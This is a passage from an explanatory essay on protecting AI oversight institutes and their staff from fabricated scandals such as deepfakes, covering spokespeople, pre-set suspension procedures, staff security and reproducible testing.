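This threat seems the most serious of the three for a small body. It can do harm even if few people see the fabrication and nobody believes it for long, and a correction doesn't undo that harm. The evidence is still mostly circumstantial, because the surveys can't separate harassment from other reasons for leaving.

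### Protections with some evidence behind them

No experiment has tested any of these protections on an oversight body, so the arguments for them rely on analogies, some better than others.

An institution with several well-known members should suffer less spillover, because people can also judge it by the others. The British institute, with two directors, a vice-chair and a well-known chief scientist, is better placed than an American centre whose acting head also runs its parent agency.

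However, each additional spokesperson is also a possible target. If doubling an institute's spokespeople also doubles the number of fakes, its expected loss of trust stays about the same, and twice as many people suffer. Having several spokespeople helps most when the number of fakes doesn't depend on the number of targets. It also helps after a fake, because someone the public already knows can speak while the accused is away.

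The institute could make outsiders less likely to read a suspension as an admission of guilt by announcing in advance that anyone facing a serious allegation will step aside on full pay while outside experts examine the evidence. Stepping aside would then reveal almost nothing about guilt. The procedure needs to set a deadline, because a long inquiry also does harm, and to commit the institute to announcing the result as prominently as the suspension.

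A procedure that an institute writes during a scandal, as the Supreme Court did with its ethics code, will look like a defence of the person involved. There is no direct evidence that one written beforehand works better, but it can hardly look as self-serving.

In the first hours, the institute can say it doesn't yet know whether a recording is real and release any records that would help settle the question. This is safer than a bare denial or an apology. The institute should also address the accusation against the institution. Even if a director is cleared of rigging a test, someone else might have been able to rig it, so the institute should explain who checks the results.

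General warnings about deepfakes are less effective because they can also cast doubt on true accusations. An oversight body that keeps telling the public to distrust recordings would make it easier for any of its own staff who had done wrong to deny it.

Practical measures for staff include legal help, home security, having someone else read the abusive messages, and removing private details from the internet in advance. Shambaugh had taken the last step and thought it helped. Nobody seems to have tested whether such support keeps people in their jobs, but it is worth having even if the effect is modest, because the victims need it anyway.

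The most useful protection may be work that others can repeat. If a second laboratory can run the same test on the same model and get the same answer, the result remains credible despite a scandal about the person who ran it first. The British institute publishes many of its testing tools, including Inspect, so that other researchers can use them. Secrecy has the opposite effect, and may have added to the loss of trust after the climate emails were stolen. Some results, such as those on biological weapons, have to stay confidential, but another government's institute can check them. Because the American centre has decided to stop publishing its research, its conclusions depend more on the reputations of a few people, at a time when it has no permanent director.
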